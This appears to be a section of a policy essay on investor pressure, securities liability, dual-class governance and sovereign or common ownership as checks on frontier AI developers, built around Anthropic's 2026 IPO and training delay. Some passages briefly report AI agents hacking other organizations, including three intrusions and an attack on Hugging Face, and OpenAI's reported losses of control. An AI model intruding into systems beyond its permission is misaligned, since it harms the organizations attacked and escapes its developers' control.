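Before a company can sell shares to the public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review its prospectus and can ask for more information about its risks and obligations. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* noted that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and in its public filing of October 26. The company supplied the figures a week later. The SEC may have asked for them, or Anthropic may have been waiting for its quarterly accounts. Either way, the rules led Anthropic to disclose spending commitments that a private company could have kept to itself.

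Buyers can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a prospectus contains a material misstatement or leaves out a fact needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose that a serious omission came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to $60. The maximum claim would be:

($83 − $60) × 980 million ≈ $22.5 billion

Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Even so, the sum is more than 50,000 times the $400,000 that OpenAI would owe California if a court counted only its 80 reported losses of control. A securities suit is one of the few legal threats large enough to matter to a frontier developer's finances.

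Liability for misleading investors deters only concealment. A company that accurately describes a dangerous testing program and then has an accident has not misled anyone, so Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings may protect the company better than they protect the public. Because the company pays the damages, its current shareholders bear much of the cost, including some who bought after the accident.

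OpenAI investors have fewer of these rights for now because Section 11 applies only to registered offerings, though federal law also prohibits fraud in private share sales. OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing next year, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

### Votes and board seats

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. The prospectus sets out five classes of stock:

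| Class | Holder | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Profits and one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Profits but generally no votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, no profits |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, no profits |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Votes on a few matters, no profits |

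Anthropic intends the trust to be independent, with members who have no financial interest in the company. Even if all public shareholders agreed on a slower or faster release schedule, they could not replace most of the directors or pass an ordinary resolution without the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic warned buyers about this limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those at other founder-controlled companies.

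This structure protects a cautious board from impatient shareholders, but it works only if the people in charge are cautious. Each co-founder also holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so the founders have a strong financial interest in growth too. The trust could resist them, but thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

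Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At $83 a share, they would need about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could afford. Shareholders could argue that directors neglected either safety or profit. Both claims would be difficult to win, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict and acted rationally.

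Refusing new capital would not put much immediate pressure on Anthropic either. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30 and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi, before the offering brought in tens of billions more. Its business partners have more practical influence. Google and Amazon own nonvoting shares, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power and resell its models, so either could affect its plans through a contract. Partners can also go to the government, as Amazon did when it warned officials about Fable 5.

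### After the hacking incidents

Investors did not visibly turn away from developers whose agents had hacked other organizations. On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% higher than in March.

The reported talks don't clearly show how investors reacted to the delay. Talks on that scale usually begin well before reporters hear of them, and some investors may already have known about the delay. Nor has anyone yet paid the price under discussion. Still, the report suggests that OpenAI hoped for a much higher valuation despite the attack on Hugging Face in July and the loss of a planned product.

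Anthropic's public offering provides better evidence, because people actually bought the shares.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | Private funding round | $965 billion |
| Mid-August | About two weeks after Anthropic disclosed three intrusions | $2 trillion |
| October 26 | Prospectus published | $1.5 trillion |
| November 18 | Shares priced at $83 | $1.5 trillion |
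| November 30 | Shares reached $99 | $1.8 trillion |

The August and October values are market estimates reported by Yeni Şafak, and the last value is the offering valuation scaled up to the new share price. The August peak came after Anthropic's disclosure, so the intrusions did not cause an immediate collapse. Yeni Şafak links the later fall to slower growth and price competition. Quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% to 45%.

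Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. They did so even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 4.4% over the preceding week.

Investors may ignore safety, or they may have correctly expected the incidents to cost the developers little. No authority is known to have fined Anthropic over the intrusions, and California did not sue OpenAI until November. Facebook's shares behaved similarly in 2019, rising on news of a $5 billion penalty that investors had expected. Share prices reflect expected penalties along with everything else that affects profits, so investors cannot be relied on to punish conduct that regulators leave alone.

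### Voluntary delays

On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. The delay postponed the start of pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic: Βάζει φρένο στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

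Anthropic's shares rose 8% that day, to $99. Its chief financial officer had sold shares at about $90 and $92 on November 27, the previous trading day, according to Rao's *SEC Form 4*. No significant investor is known to have objected to the delay. The complaints that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* came instead from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

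Anthropic's share price may have risen for reasons other than investors liking caution. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so it had new products to sell, and a model that had not yet entered training would have earned nothing for months. Investors may also have hoped that the laws Amodei proposed in the same essay would slow competitors or prevent another sudden shutdown. In addition, the price was based on trading in only about 5% of the company's shares, the portion included in the offering.

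The cost of a six-week delay is also small relative to Anthropic's value. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If the company lost six weeks of growth at that pace, its annual revenue would be about $14 billion lower than otherwise, which is less than 1% of its market value.

OpenAI probably sacrificed more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was close to release. OpenAI is a private company, so it has no daily share price, and angry investors could complain without the public hearing of it. The funding talks suggest only that any complaints did not stop the company from seeking more money.

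These episodes weaken the excuse that investors force developers to race, since both companies slowed without visible punishment from investors. A delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers for six months would be a harder test. Thezvi had understood the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow significantly only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes a little further, but Amodei still opposes a pause. Sam Altman warned in November that the race to build more powerful AI could encourage excessive risk-taking, TheWrap reported.

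### Governments as owners

Foreign governments own parts of several frontier developers through sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money. Singapore's GIC co-led the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Abu Dhabi's MGX also invested in that round and has backed OpenAI and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was uneasy about Gulf investment. In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, he accepted that it would probably enrich dictators, but argued that a purely financial stake was less dangerous than building large data centers in the region. Such a stake gives a foreign government a reason to oppose rules that would reduce the company's value, including rules in its own country, even though it does not let that government direct the company's research. A fund that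 holds stakes in several competing developers has a strong interest in lenient treatment of the whole industry and little reason to care which developer wins.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to acquire about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive in grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Intel does not train frontier models, so the stake has little direct bearing on whether the government would restrain a company that does. But it sets a precedent for the government to profit when shares rise in a technology company it regulates.

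The government has a more direct conflict of interest when it takes a share of revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China in return for export licenses. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of those chips, the government would collect $2.5 billion, which it would lose by stopping the sales.

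This was leverage as defined at the start. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from adversaries, and a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. If the H200 was safe enough to sell without the payment, as an official could argue, then the government had no security reason to withhold the license. The payments may have been small so far, since Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from selling the H200 in China.

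Shared revenue would also make export orders against American developers harder to justify. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 partly to keep its abilities from foreigners, while the administration was prepared to profit from selling China the chips used to train competing models.

### Owners of the whole market

The investor in the earlier example owned one company, but most large funds own shares in thousands. This is the best reason to think some investors might want restraint. Madison Condon made the general argument in a paper on climate change, *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A fund that owns shares across the economy loses money when one company's pollution harms the others, so it may gain by making the polluter stop, even if the polluter's shares fall.

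The same reasoning applies to an AI accident. Suppose an index fund owns 1% of the developer in the example and 1% of every other company. It makes the same $593 million net gain on its developer shares, but it also bears $1 billion of the $100 billion in expected losses elsewhere. The early release therefore leaves the fund $407 million worse off, so unlike the first investor, it should oppose the release.

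Investors differ in how much they would gain from slowing developers down. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic's private placement, according to Asianet Newsable, and it also sells the chips that developers use, so it has more to gain from faster development than an ordinary shareholder does. Diversified funds also own Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, whose shares might fall if developers slowed down, which would offset some of the benefit of fewer accidents. No fund's returns reflect all the harm an accident could do. A fund would lose money if a cyberattack stopped factories, but deaths and the exposure of medical records might barely affect its returns.

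Index funds also compete partly by charging low fees, which leaves them little money to study a developer's test environment. If one fund paid for that work, its competitors' customers would share the benefit. Individual investors have even less reason to spend money on oversight. Anthropic planned to sell them as much as 20% of its offering, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

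Funds that tried to slow the whole industry could face an antitrust suit. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The funds denied it. Asking every frontier developer to delay its next model would look much the same to a hostile attorney general, even if the purpose was safety. A fund would take less legal risk by pressing a single developer for better testing, but that developer might then lose customers to a less careful competitor in which the fund also owns shares.
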